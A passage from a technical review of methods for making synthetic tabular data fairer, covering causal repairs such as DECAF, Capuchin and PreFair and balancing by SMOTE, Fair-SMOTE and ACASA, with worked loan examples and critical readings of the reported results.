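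Nagesh and colleagues wrongly say that sampling the groups equally often gives demographic parity "by construction". Parity concerns the outcome rate within each group, not the groups' sizes. If the generator learned the lender's table perfectly, it would produce 500 men with an approval rate of 50% and 500 women with a rate of 25%, so the gap would still be 0.25. They also credit a setting called guidance with bringing the groups closer together, but their experiments use guidance strength 1, which is ordinary sampling for the chosen group. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

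They still report the highest average parity ratio in their comparison, 0.702 against 0.462 for real data. This ratio is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. The baselines include FairTabDDPM (2025), a diffusion model with a fairness penalty, and FairCB, a method that resamples records to balance classes. Each entry gives the parity ratio, then the AUC on real records.

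| Training data | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 / 0.826 | 0.687 / 0.689 | 0.885 / 0.609 |
| FairTabDDPM | 0.543 / 0.893 | 0.337 / 0.917 | 0.558 / 0.745 |
| FairCB | 0.286 / 0.915 | 0.719 / 0.907 | 0.675 / 0.771 |

FairTabDDPM on Adult and FairCB on Bank were both slightly fairer and much more accurate than FairDiffuseVQVAE. The advantage of FairDiffuseVQVAE is therefore limited to COMPAS, where its AUC of 0.609 is not far above guessing. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, so a model that has learned little about the outcome tends to treat groups alike. Lost information could thus explain much of the improvement. The results also varied widely between three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.236 for the parity ratio on Bank. The claimed 47% improvement over FairTabDDPM is also doubtful because that baseline's fairness and AUC figures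 on Bank and COMPAS are identical to those of TabDDPM, the version without a fairness penalty. This suggests a copying error or a penalty that had no effect.

Language models can also generate tables, by writing each row as text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, distinguish between generators that prompt a model with examples and those that fine-tune a model on the table, and list the parity gap among the evaluation measures. Without a correction, language models do not reliably improve parity. In Nagesh and colleagues' comparison, GReaT, a fine-tuned language model, gave a parity ratio of 0.249 on Adult, lower than the 0.309 for real data. It was also less fair than real data on COMPAS, but fairer on Bank. Krchova and colleagues' correction could be applied to such a table because it does not need access to the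 generator. It can take its probabilities from a separate classifier trained on the finished synthetic records.

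## Removing only the unfair pathways

Demographic parity treats every difference between groups as something to remove. Researchers who favour causal repairs object that some differences have legitimate reasons, and that erasing them means treating similar people differently. In one version of the lender's table, differences in income fully explained the gap of 0.25. Kamiran and Calders' relabelling would still promote 60 refused women and demote 60 approved men. If the model that ranks applicants relies on income, the approval rates change as follows:

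| | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Low income | 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 50% | 40% | 25% | 40% |

The groups now have equal approval rates, but women have an advantage over men with the same income. A repair that treats income as a legitimate factor would not change this table.

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, found a similar effect in COMPAS. They applied the repairs of Feldman and colleagues and of Calmon and colleagues to a simplified version of the data. Both repairs brought the average predictions for Black and white defendants closer together, but increased the racial differences among defendants with the same number of convictions and severity of charge. Some of these increases were not statistically significant. The test also put both methods at a disadvantage, because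 it repaired only the training data, while the methods are designed to transform new cases too.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows which attributes directly affect which others. Each attribute is a point, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from a cause to its effect. The direct causes of an attribute are its parents. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, contrast two such paths:

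- Race → postcode → loan
- Education → résumé → job

The paths have the same shape and could produce the same statistical pattern in the data, so only human judgement can tell them apart. The postcode path describes redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to people from certain areas, while the résumé path describes an employer who values experience. If lenders also discriminated by race directly, deleting the race column would strengthen the apparent link between postcode and loan, because postcode would stand in for race.

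Conditional fairness, which compares groups within each level of an admissible attribute, can also mislead. Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented colleges. The figures below are admissions per 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| College I, department B | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| College II, department A | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
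| College II, department B | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 |

College I admits 32% of each sex, but its departments select by hobbies, which differ between men and women, so the equal rates hide discrimination. College II admits 50% of each sex and selects only by qualifications. Both of its departments admit a larger share of men because qualified men and women apply to different departments, so comparing admission rates within departments would wrongly suggest discrimination.

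Salimi and colleagues propose a criterion called justifiable fairness, which compares what would happen if someone set a person's sex from outside. They write this intervention as do(S = s). With O for the outcome, the criterion requires

P(O = o | do(S = man), do(K = k)) = P(O = o | do(S = woman), do(K = k))

for every set of attributes K that includes all the admissible ones. A sufficient condition is that every directed path from sex to the outcome passes through an admissible attribute. College II passes, because changing an applicant's sex while fixing the department would not alter their qualifications. College I fails, because it would alter their hobbies.

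### How DECAF generates a record

DECAF is a generative adversarial network built around a causal graph. It works in four steps:

1. Put the columns in an order in which causes come before their effects.
2. Give each column its own small generator, which receives only the values of that column's parents and some random noise.
3. Train all the generators together against a discriminator that compares complete synthetic records with real ones.
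4. When producing the final table, choose which edges to cut. Wherever an edge is cut, give the generator a substitute for the parent's value.

Suppose half of the lender's male applicants and half of its female applicants have long careers. The lender approved 80% of men with long careers and 20% of men with short ones, but only 50% of women with long careers and none with short ones. To cut the edge from sex to approval, DECAF can draw a substitute sex at random from the applicant pool, which is 60% men. The approval probability is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 for an applicant with a long career and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for one with a short career. These probabilities are the same for men and women, and the synthetic record still shows the person's original sex.

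The substitute can also be a fixed value. If it is always "man", the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the overall approval rate rises from 40% to 50%. Van Breugel and colleagues recommend a fixed value when one group is known to have suffered discrimination, because a random substitute still disadvantages some people by chance.

The trained generators do not change, so a publisher can use them to produce tables for several fairness definitions. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* applied the same cuts to ten generators, so the technique is not specific to DECAF.

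### Which edges to cut

The choice of edges to remove depends on the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of columns that, once known, leaves the others with nothing to add to a prediction of the outcome. It consists of the outcome's parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. DECAF supports three main definitions of fairness, including fairness through unawareness, which only forbids a model from using the protected attribute explicitly.

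| Definition | Edges to cut | Columns cut off from income in Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | The edge between the protected attribute and the outcome, and one of the two edges into any column that both affect | Sex |
| Conditional fairness | Edges between the outcome and boundary columns that are still related to the protected attribute once the admissible attributes are known | Sex, marital status, relationship |
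| Demographic parity | Edges between the outcome and all boundary columns related to the protected attribute | Sex, marital status, relationship, occupation, working hours, type of employer, education |

If a publisher shuffled the sex column, sex would be unrelated to everything else in the table, and any model tested on that table would appear to satisfy parity. But among real applicants, women would still have more career breaks, so a model that penalised career breaks would approve fewer women. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore call synthetic data fair only if the best possible model trained on it is fair when applied to the original population.

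Their proof for parity starts from the best model's score, which is the probability of a positive label in the synthetic data, P′(Y = 1 | x). This score depends only on the columns in the outcome's Markov boundary after the cuts. If none of those columns is related to sex in the original population, the score cannot be related to sex there either. The same argument applies to conditional fairness once the admissible attributes are known. The guarantee thus covers users who care only about accuracy, as long as they have enough data and a flexible enough model to come close to the best one, and the generators have learned the real distribution.

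### DECAF's results on Adult

van Breugel and colleagues trained a small neural network on each synthetic table and tested it on real records from Adult. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training data | Demographic parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| DECAF, no cuts, sex column deleted first | 0.044 | 0.769 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.054 | 0.765 |
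| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.001 | 0.672 |
| FairGAN | 0.097 | 0.766 |

Moving DECAF from conditional fairness to demographic parity narrowed the gap by only 0.038 but lowered AUC by 0.097, because it removed the links between income and education, occupation, working hours and type of employer. This supports the view that full parity erases useful information. FairGAN, which pursues parity without a causal graph, had about the same AUC as DECAF did under conditional fairness, but its gap was more than twice as large.

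The results give less evidence about the value of cutting indirect pathways. Deleting the sex column before training gave almost the same gap and AUC as the cuts for conditional fairness, and the small difference was well within the variation between runs. The experiment also did not measure the gap among people with the same admissible attributes, which conditional fairness is meant to remove.

### Repairing records without a graph

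Capuchin, built by Salimi and colleagues, edits the real table and does not need a causal graph. The user only sorts the attributes into admissible and inadmissible ones. The system then adds and deletes records until the label is independent of the protected and inadmissible attributes among people with the same admissible attributes. Salimi and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient for justifiable fairness in any model that closely reproduces the label probabilities in the repaired table.

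Their worked example can be read as a table of loan decisions. Among seven applicants with the same income, the lender refused three men and two women and approved two men and no women. The repair deletes one refused man and one refused woman and adds an approved woman. This leaves two refused and two approved men, and one refused and one approved woman, so both sexes have an approval rate of 50%. Deleting both women instead would also meet the condition, with two changes rather than three, so preferring small repairs does not by itself protect small groups.

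Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. One of Capuchin's methods passes the problem to a solver for logical constraints, which can also carry out a partial repair. A simpler method, independent coupling, calculates the new distribution directly:

P′(y, s, i, a) = P(y, a) P(s, i, a) / P(a)

Here y is the label, s the protected attribute, i the inadmissible attributes and a the admissible ones. Everyone with the same admissible attributes gets the same chance of a positive label, and the mix of people stays the same, so the guarantee also holds for new applicants from the same population. The other methods achieve this only approximately.

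On the Adult dataset, a partial repair removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Salimi and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing men's and women's odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible attributes. Capuchin's repairs reduced bias about as much as dropping sex and marital status from the training data, with much higher accuracy. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), an overview of this work, says accuracy was higher because the repairs enforced independence only approximately.

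### Adding a privacy guarantee

Editing real records does not protect the privacy of the people in them. *PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) combined justifiable fairness with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the published data. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values give stronger privacy.

PreFair modifies a private generator called MST. MST estimates how strongly each pair of columns is related, links all the columns into a tree that favours the strongest relationships, and measures noisy counts for each linked pair. It then generates the columns one at a time along the tree. PreFair allows an outcome to be linked only to admissible attributes or other outcomes, so every route from sex to income must pass through an admissible attribute. The tree records statistical relationships and need not be a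 correct causal graph.

Finding the best fair tree is also NP-hard. An exhaustive search finds it when there is no noise. But the search has to divide the privacy budget among so many measurements that it often does worse than a fast method that adds one link at a time. The table compares the fast method with unmodified MST at ε = 1, using a neural network trained on the synthetic data. Census-KDD is a larger census dataset with the same income threshold as Adult.

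| Dataset | Parity gap, % of MST's | Conditional gap, % of MST's | Accuracy, % of MST's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 64.4 | 64.8 | 99.8 |
| COMPAS | 66.2 | 50.0 | 86.2 |
| Census-KDD | 62.5 | 22.5 | 99.6 |

The method targets the conditional gap, which fell much more than the parity gap on Census-KDD but no more than the parity gap on Adult. PreFair's 16% loss of AUC in tests by Panagiotou and colleagues suggests that accuracy may understate the loss in predictive performance.

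### When relevant attributes are missing or ambiguous

Blocking an inadmissible attribute also removes any legitimate information it carries. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a town that depends on one large factory. News that the factory will close makes the town's postcode a useful sign of future default, even though postcode is also related to race. In another example, wealthier students get higher test scores through better preparation, but a high score from a poor student may show resilience, which the table does not record.

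The LatentPre method adds a hidden factor that affects the label and some inadmissible attributes but is independent of the protected attribute. An algorithm alternates between estimating each person's hidden factor and updating the probabilities that connect it to the other columns. To make the factor identifiable, the method divides the inadmissible attributes that the factor affects into two groups and removes the direct links between the groups. It then generates new values and drops the hidden factor from the table.

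To simulate ambiguity, Zheng and colleagues reclassified some useful attributes as inadmissible. LatentPre reduced discrimination by 80% on Adult, 46% on COMPAS and 77% on Census-KDD, and lowered AUC by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2% respectively. The results were similar when they deleted the attributes instead.

The independence assumption is doubtful in their own postcode example. In a segregated region, a factory closure could affect one racial group far more than another, so local economic conditions would not be independent of race. Dropping the hidden factor also creates a problem, because a model must then infer resilience from test scores. Unless the model also has data on students' family backgrounds, it infers the same resilience from the same score, and wealthier students regain part of their advantage.

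### Who decides what is admissible

The case for causal repair depends on classifying columns as admissible or inadmissible. This classification can't be determined from the data, and researchers classify the same columns differently. Salimi and colleagues treat marital status in the Adult dataset as inadmissible. They report that the income column gives household income for married people and that men in the data are more likely than women to be married, so marital status favours men for reasons unrelated to their own earnings. Van Breugel and colleagues also cut the edge from marital status to income, but Pujol and colleagues treat marital status as admissible in a worked example.

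Attributes that most researchers accept are also open to dispute. Salimi and colleagues assume that sex may affect income through education and occupation, and that race may affect predictions of reoffending through prior convictions. If employers kept women out of well-paid occupations, or police arrested Black people more readily, the repair would preserve the effects of that discrimination, whereas supporters of parity would remove them.

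Salimi and colleagues reply that only users can make this classification, so they treat it as part of the problem definition. van Breugel and colleagues say that fairness depends on context and requires careful public debate. These replies make the value judgement explicit but leave open who should make it. When an organisation publishes a repaired table, it decides for every later user, including those who would have classified occupation differently.

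### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

DECAF also needs a graph. Algorithms can estimate one from data, but several graphs with arrows in different directions may fit equally well. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that any graph compatible with the data lets the generators learn the right distribution, and that their three main fairness definitions require only certain relationships in the graph to be correct. Some other causal definitions require the arrows to point in the right directions.

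They tested this on a credit dataset by randomly removing, adding or reversing edges. Removing edges lowered the quality of the data, while adding or reversing them had little effect, and DECAF still reduced bias. However, they avoided adding edges that would create new indirect paths from ethnicity to approval. Random errors may be less harmful than systematic ones, such as when an expert overlooks a path through which discrimination occurs.

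Hidden causes can make a repair harmful even if everyone agrees on what is admissible. Suppose College II has equal numbers of male and female applicants and its table does not record qualifications. Capuchin would require equal admission rates for men and women within each department. Independent coupling would set the rate at 50 of 60 applicants (83%) in department A and 50 of 140 (36%) in department B. Women's overall admission rate would rise from 50% to 60% and men's would fall from 50% to 40%, although the college had judged everyone by their qualifications. Recording qualifications and treating them as admissible would avoid this error.

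DECAF's theory assumes that the table contains every common cause of its columns. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that the method can still work with hidden causes if the order of generation correctly describes the observed data. They concede that correcting for hidden causes, which some definitions of fairness require, is not generally possible. When they hid the education column in the credit dataset, DECAF still reduced bias and produced better data than FairGAN. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one hidden cause in one dataset.

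### Why the cuts cannot secure equal opportunity

Cutting edges can make predictions independent of sex but still violate equal opportunity, which compares predictions only among people with the positive label. In the example with long and short careers, a model trained on the repaired table approves everyone with a long career, since their probability of 0.68 is above the cut-off of 0.5. It approves half of the men and half of the women, satisfying parity. Among the people the lender had approved, 240 of the 300 men and all 100 women had long careers. The true positive rates are therefore 0.8 for men and 1 for women, and the equal opportunity gap is 0.2.

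The gap arises because the original labels still depend on sex. The lender had demanded more of women, so the women it approved had longer careers. van Breugel and colleagues accept this limit and add that equal opportunity depends on the final model, which someone publishing a table does not control. In PreFair's tests, the difference in true positive rates fell to between 68% and 82% of MST's on the three datasets, but Pujol and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee such improvements.

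## Balancing groups and outcomes with synthetic records

Cutting causal links requires a judgement about every column and can still leave an equal opportunity gap. Researchers who see scarcity as the main problem want to change less, because the records in each cell (a combination of group and outcome) may be accurate even when there are too few of them. Suppose a fire destroyed the files of many women whom the lender had approved. The 100 surviving files would still show how income, debts and careers go together among approved women. Relabelling refused women as approved would add false outcomes, and cutting the link between income and approval would delete a true relationship. Adding synthetic records of approved women would correct the shortage without changing the statistics within any cell.

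The simplest version is full balancing, which adds records until every cell is as large as the largest one. The lender's table needs 200 synthetic records of approved women, modelled on the 100 real ones, to bring all four cells to 300. Women then make up half of the 1,200 rows and both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the table also satisfies demographic parity. Errors on approved women then count as much in training as errors on any other cell.

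The argument for balancing depends on why the cell is small. Ma and colleagues distinguish sampling imbalance, where the table misrepresents the population, from population imbalance, where groups or outcomes are unequal in the population itself. If a fire destroyed some of the women's files, the lender should add only enough synthetic records to replace those it lost, which may be fewer than 200. If the lender approved few women, full balancing deliberately departs from the real proportions to make the model fairer, and the model's predictions for the real population may become less accurate.

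### Interpolating a record with SMOTE

The best-known way to create such records is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which dates from 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite it, half of them outside computer science. SMOTE takes a record x from the scarce class, finds its five nearest neighbours in that class, picks one of them, x′, and places a new record at a random point on the line between the two:

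x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

In Chawla's worked example, the record is (6, 4) and its neighbour is (4, 3). If these numbers are an approved woman's years in work and her income in tens of thousands of dollars, a λ of 0.5 gives a synthetic woman with five years in work, an income of $35,000 and the label 1. The lender needs to triple the class, so SMOTE creates two records from each real one, using two different neighbours.

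Copying the 100 women would produce the same cell sizes. In *SMOTE* (2002, online version 2011), Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues preferred interpolation because a decision tree trained on copies tends to draw a small box around each repeated record, so it learns little about similar people. Interpolated records fill the space between real ones and lead the tree to draw larger boxes. On mammography data with 260 positive and 10,923 negative examples, high amounts of oversampling by copying produced much larger trees than interpolation did, and those trees recognised fewer of the positive cases.

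SMOTE was designed to balance outcomes and ignores protected groups. The lender has 400 approvals and 600 refusals, so ordinary SMOTE would add 200 synthetic approvals, about 150 for men and 50 for women. The approval rate would rise to 60% for men and 33% for women, widening the gap from 0.25 to 0.27.

### Fair-SMOTE and generators for each cell

In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) found this problem in the Adult dataset, where men make up 86% of high earners. Their method, Fair-SMOTE, divides the table into cells and enlarges each one to the size of the largest. For every new record, it picks a random parent record and its two nearest neighbours in the same cell. Each text column takes its value from one of these three records at random. Each numeric or yes/no column has a 0.8 probability of changing from the parent's value.

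Fair-SMOTE then removes records that fail situation testing. It trains a model on the balanced table, flips the protected attribute in each record and deletes the record if the prediction changes. In the original datasets, between 3% and 19% of records failed such a test. This step drops the assumption that the cells are sound, since it is meant to remove biased labels. However, a deleted record's label may have been correct, because a changed prediction shows only that the model relies on the protected attribute.

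The table shows results for logistic regression on unmodified test data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Dataset | Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Parity gap | True positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Original | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Adult | SMOTE | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Adult | Fair-SMOTE | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| COMPAS | Original | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
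| COMPAS | SMOTE | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| COMPAS | Fair-SMOTE | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Fair-SMOTE nearly eliminated both gaps on Adult, but accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on both datasets, and the true positive rate also fell on COMPAS. The table therefore does not support Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that fairness no longer requires sacrificing performance. Ordinary SMOTE slightly reduced both gaps with random forests on Adult, although they report that it consistently increases bias.

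These results combine the effects of balancing and deleting records. In *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran studied the deletion step separately on ten datasets. Deleting records from the original data improved fairness but reduced predictive performance. The effect was less reliable after balancing. The deletion step removed at most 13% of the records after Fair-SMOTE's balancing step, but up to half of the COMPAS training data after some methods that concentrate new records near the model's decision boundary.

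A generator fitted to the data can replace interpolation. In *SynthFair*, Hattatoğlu, Qahtan and colleagues train a conditional GAN that takes the cell as an input, and use it to fill every smaller cell. They also offer a version of SMOTE that first clusters the data and interpolates only within clusters, because a line between two distant approved applicants could run through an area where the lender refused almost everyone. A single conditional generator can learn from all 1,000 of the lender's records, while a separate generator for approved women has only 100. Training on all the records could help the generator learn patterns that men and women have in common, but it could also make the synthetic women resemble men too closely.

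### How balancing moves the decision boundary

Ma and colleagues' formula for the effect of adding approved women can also be expressed as a change in odds. The additions multiply the odds of approval at features x by 1 + (OR − 1)ω(x), where OR is 3 for the lender and ω(x) is women's share of the approved applicants with those features.

| Women's share of approved applicants | Odds multiplied by | New value of a 0.25 probability | Lowest old probability that reaches 0.5 |
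|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Where every approved applicant is a woman, a probability of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.5, which is enough for approval. No probability falls, so a model that learns the new probabilities exactly still approves everyone it approved before, along with some people who were just below the cut-off. These include men with similar features, because the model does not use sex.

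The equal opportunity gap narrows only if these extra approvals raise women's true positive rate more than men's. Suppose 47 of the 400 applicants with label 1 were just below the cut-off and now get approved, 19 women and 28 men. The true positive rate rises by 19 percentage points for the 100 women with label 1 and by about nine points for the 300 men, so the gap narrows by about 0.10. It narrows because women make up 40% of the people who cross the cut-off but 25% of all applicants with label 1. If women made up less than 25% of those who cross, the gap would widen.

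Ma and colleagues turned this reasoning into a lower bound on the improvement:

reduction in gap ≥ [κc / (ω_m ω_w)] × log(1 + (OR − 1)(ω_w + κ))

In the example, the overall shares of men and women among approved applicants, ω_m and ω_w, are 0.75 and 0.25. The constant κ is the extra share of women just below the cut-off, which is at least 0.15 here. The constant c is the minimum density of approved applicants in that same region. With c = 0.2, the bound guarantees a reduction of about 0.09, slightly less than the actual reduction. The theorem also assumes that women's true positive rate does not overtake men's after balancing.

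Correcting only the group sizes can move the boundary the other way, especially when women have a low approval rate. If the lender added 200 women, 25% of them approved, the overall approval rate would fall from 40% to 37.5%. In their analysis of full balancing, Ma and colleagues therefore equalise the approval rates first, then the group sizes, and finally the numbers of approvals and refusals. By adding 200 approved women, the lender completes all three steps at once.

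### The guarantee and the cost of generator errors

The combined theorem adds up the effects of the three steps and subtracts a penalty for imperfect synthetic records:

reduction in gap ≥ [κc / (ω_m ω_w)] × h − C√ε

h = log(1 + (OR − 1)(ω_w + κ)) + c′(α₁ − 1/2) + log(1/ρ)

The three terms of h correspond to approval rates, group sizes and outcomes. Here α₁ is the men's share of the table after the first step, ρ is their odds of approval, and c′ measures how strongly scores respond to the group shares. For the lender, α₁ is 1/2 and ρ is 1, so only the first term remains. The theorem applies when neither group's approval rate exceeds 50%.

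The generator error ε measures how much the distribution of the synthetic records differs from the real one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Cells that need more synthetic records count more toward ε. In the lender's balanced table, the 200 synthetic records for women are one sixth of the rows, so ε is one sixth of the error of the generator that produced them.

This penalty is severe because C is at least 8√2, or about 11.3, under Ma and colleagues' definitions. In the example, where the bound before the penalty is 0.09, the generator's error for approved women would have to be below about 0.0004 to guarantee any improvement. A generator trained on 100 records is very unlikely to achieve this. The theorem explains when balancing should help, but it cannot guarantee that it will help with a table like the lender's. It also gives no guarantee for SMOTE, whose synthetic records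 all lie on a limited number of lines between real records. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of error need not be small for such a method.

Another theorem shows that an ideal model trained on the balanced synthetic table has an error rate at most 2ε above the lowest possible on a population with four equal cells. The real population does not have equal cells, and the original model may be more accurate there. For example, the lender had refused three out of four applicants with the profile whose probability rose from 0.25 to 0.5, and the new model approves all of them. If the old refusals were correct, three quarters of those approvals are mistakes.

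### Why a gap can remain after full balancing

Full balancing equalises the number of records for each combination of group and outcome but leaves differences between approved men and approved women. Suppose a model's only input is career length, and 80% of approved men and 60% of approved women have long careers, as do 25% of refused applicants of each sex.

| | Approved, original | Refused | Original probability | Approved, balanced | Balanced probability |
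|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long career | 300 | 150 | 0.67 | 420 | 0.74 |
| Short career | 100 | 450 | 0.18 | 180 | 0.29 |

Both models approve everyone with a long career and nobody with a short one. The true positive rates are 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women before and after balancing, so adding 200 perfectly realistic synthetic records of women does not change the gap of 0.2. Correctly classifying the women with short careers who are labelled as approved requires a different rule or more informative features.

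More real data would not solve this problem either. Ma and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows and the generator improves, the gap approaches the one a model would have if trained on a perfectly balanced population, and that gap may not be zero. The sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of real records, and no method can do better across all the situations they consider. Extra synthetic records cannot replace real ones, because 300 synthetic records of approved women generated from 100 real files contain no independent information about other women.

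### Choosing how much to add to each cell

Because equal cells are not necessarily the fairest choice, Ma and colleagues developed accuracy-constrained adaptive synthetic augmentation (ACASA). It searches for the number of records to add to each cell:

1. Split the real records into several parts, three in their experiments. Hold out each part in turn, fit the generator on the rest, and measure the model's error on the held-out part.
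2. Starting with no synthetic records, try changing the amount added to one cell at a time. For each option, train a model and measure its equal opportunity gap and its error on held-out real records.
3. Reject options whose error exceeds that of the model without augmentation by more than a set tolerance.
4. Adopt the remaining option with the smallest gap, if it improves the gap by more than a minimum amount.
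5. Repeat until no single change helps, then check combinations of changes near the current choice. If none of them helps, stop and fit the final generator and model on all the training data.

For the lender, ACASA might add fewer than 200 approved women, such as 120, or more than 200, or it might add some refused men. It never removes real records. It compares every option with the original model so that small losses of accuracy don't accumulate over many steps.

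Ma and colleagues proved that the selected amounts are close to the best ones if the measurements are precise enough and the gap changes smoothly with the amounts. One of their conditions can't hold with a perfect generator, because enlarging all four cells in proportion changes nothing, so many choices are equally good. They therefore also give a bound on the gap itself that doesn't require this condition.

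Imprecise estimates are the greater obstacle for small tables. With 100 approved women and a true positive rate near 0.6, the estimated rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. In experiments, ACASA accepted some improvements in the gap of 0.3 points or less. On the lender's table, it could easily select an allocation that looked fairer only by chance.

### Results in simulations and on COMPAS

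In the main simulation, Ma and colleagues generated 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative records for group A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative for group B. Each record had 15 features, whose distributions differed between the four combinations of group and outcome. The model was a logistic regression, and the figures are averages over 200 runs.

| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
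|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 0.619 | 0.771 |
| Full balancing by reweighting | 0.236 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
| ACASA with reweighting | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 | 0.821 |

Reweighting here gives each cell the same influence as full balancing would, without adding records. It reduced the gap by two thirds as much as full balancing with SMOTE did. Adaptive reweighting left a smaller gap than full balancing with SMOTE, so how much influence each cell received mattered more than creating synthetic records. ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE that creates more records in areas that are hard to classify, gave similar results.

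The accuracy figures warrant more caution because the test set contained 5,000 records from each cell. Half of the test records were therefore positive, compared with a third of the training data. This favours models trained on balanced data, so the large improvement over the original model may not carry over to the original population. The equal opportunity gap is unaffected, because changing the sizes of the test cells does not alter either group's true positive rate. ACASA also weighted the four cells equally when it checked its accuracy limit. Every augmented model in the table beat the original by more than ten points on that measure, so the limit can hardly have restricted the search.

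Other simulations varied one imbalance at a time. As the number of positive records in group B fell from 1,500 to 30, the original model's gap first widened and then narrowed, because the model was finding fewer positive cases in both groups. A very poor model can therefore have a small gap. Full balancing kept the gap much smaller over most of the range, but its results became unstable when very few real records remained.

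On COMPAS, Ma and colleagues compared men and women using age, criminal history and type of charge. They tested reweighting, SMOTE and a diffusion model over 100 random splits. Full balancing narrowed the gap between men and women with all three, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. The accuracy-limited version of ACASA allowed accuracy to fall by up to 2.5 percentage points. The positive outcome is reoffending, and the model misses female reoffenders more often than male ones. Balancing adds synthetic female reoffenders, which raises the predicted risk of people who resemble them, including women who will not reoffend.

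They then applied threshold adjustment, choosing separate cut-offs for men and women to maximise accuracy within a limit on the gap. Under the same limit, ACASA generally performed better than full balancing, which sometimes did worse than no augmentation. A plausible reason is that the separate cut-offs already correct much of the difference between the groups, so full balancing brings little further benefit but still reduces the model's accuracy.

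### Which cell to enlarge and which records to copy from

Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, tested nine variants of SMOTE on ten datasets. They combined three rules for the sizes of the cells with three rules for choosing the real records that serve as parents. The size rules were:

- Equal rates: enlarge some cells and shrink others until both groups have the same share of positive labels, without changing the total. This is the target that Kamiran and Calders use, and it would give the lender 160 approved women.
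- Targeted: enlarge only the disadvantaged group's positive cell until its odds of a positive label match the other group's. This would give the lender 300 approved women, the same as full balancing, but the two rules differ when the other cells are unequal.
- Full balancing: enlarge every cell to the size of the largest.

Fair-SMOTE's generation step, without its deletion step, created the new records from parent records. The parents were random records, records near the decision boundary, or records drawn with a probability that depended on their distance from that boundary.

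One practical reason to target the scarce positive cell, as Hattatoğlu and colleagues point out, is that raising a small group's positive predictions takes fewer changes than lowering a large group's. To satisfy the 80% rule, the lender could approve 60 more women or about 113 fewer men.

The next table gives results for race on the Adult dataset with logistic regression. Each difference is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the other group's, so a positive number means the gap has reversed. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases.

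| Cell sizes | Parents | Parity ratio | Parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Equal rates | Random | 0.73 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Equal rates | Near boundary | 1.21 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Equal rates | Weighted | 2.46 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Targeted | Random | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
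| Targeted | Near boundary | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Targeted | Weighted | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Full balancing | Random | 0.79 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Full balancing | Near boundary | 0.76 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Full balancing | Weighted | 2.23 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

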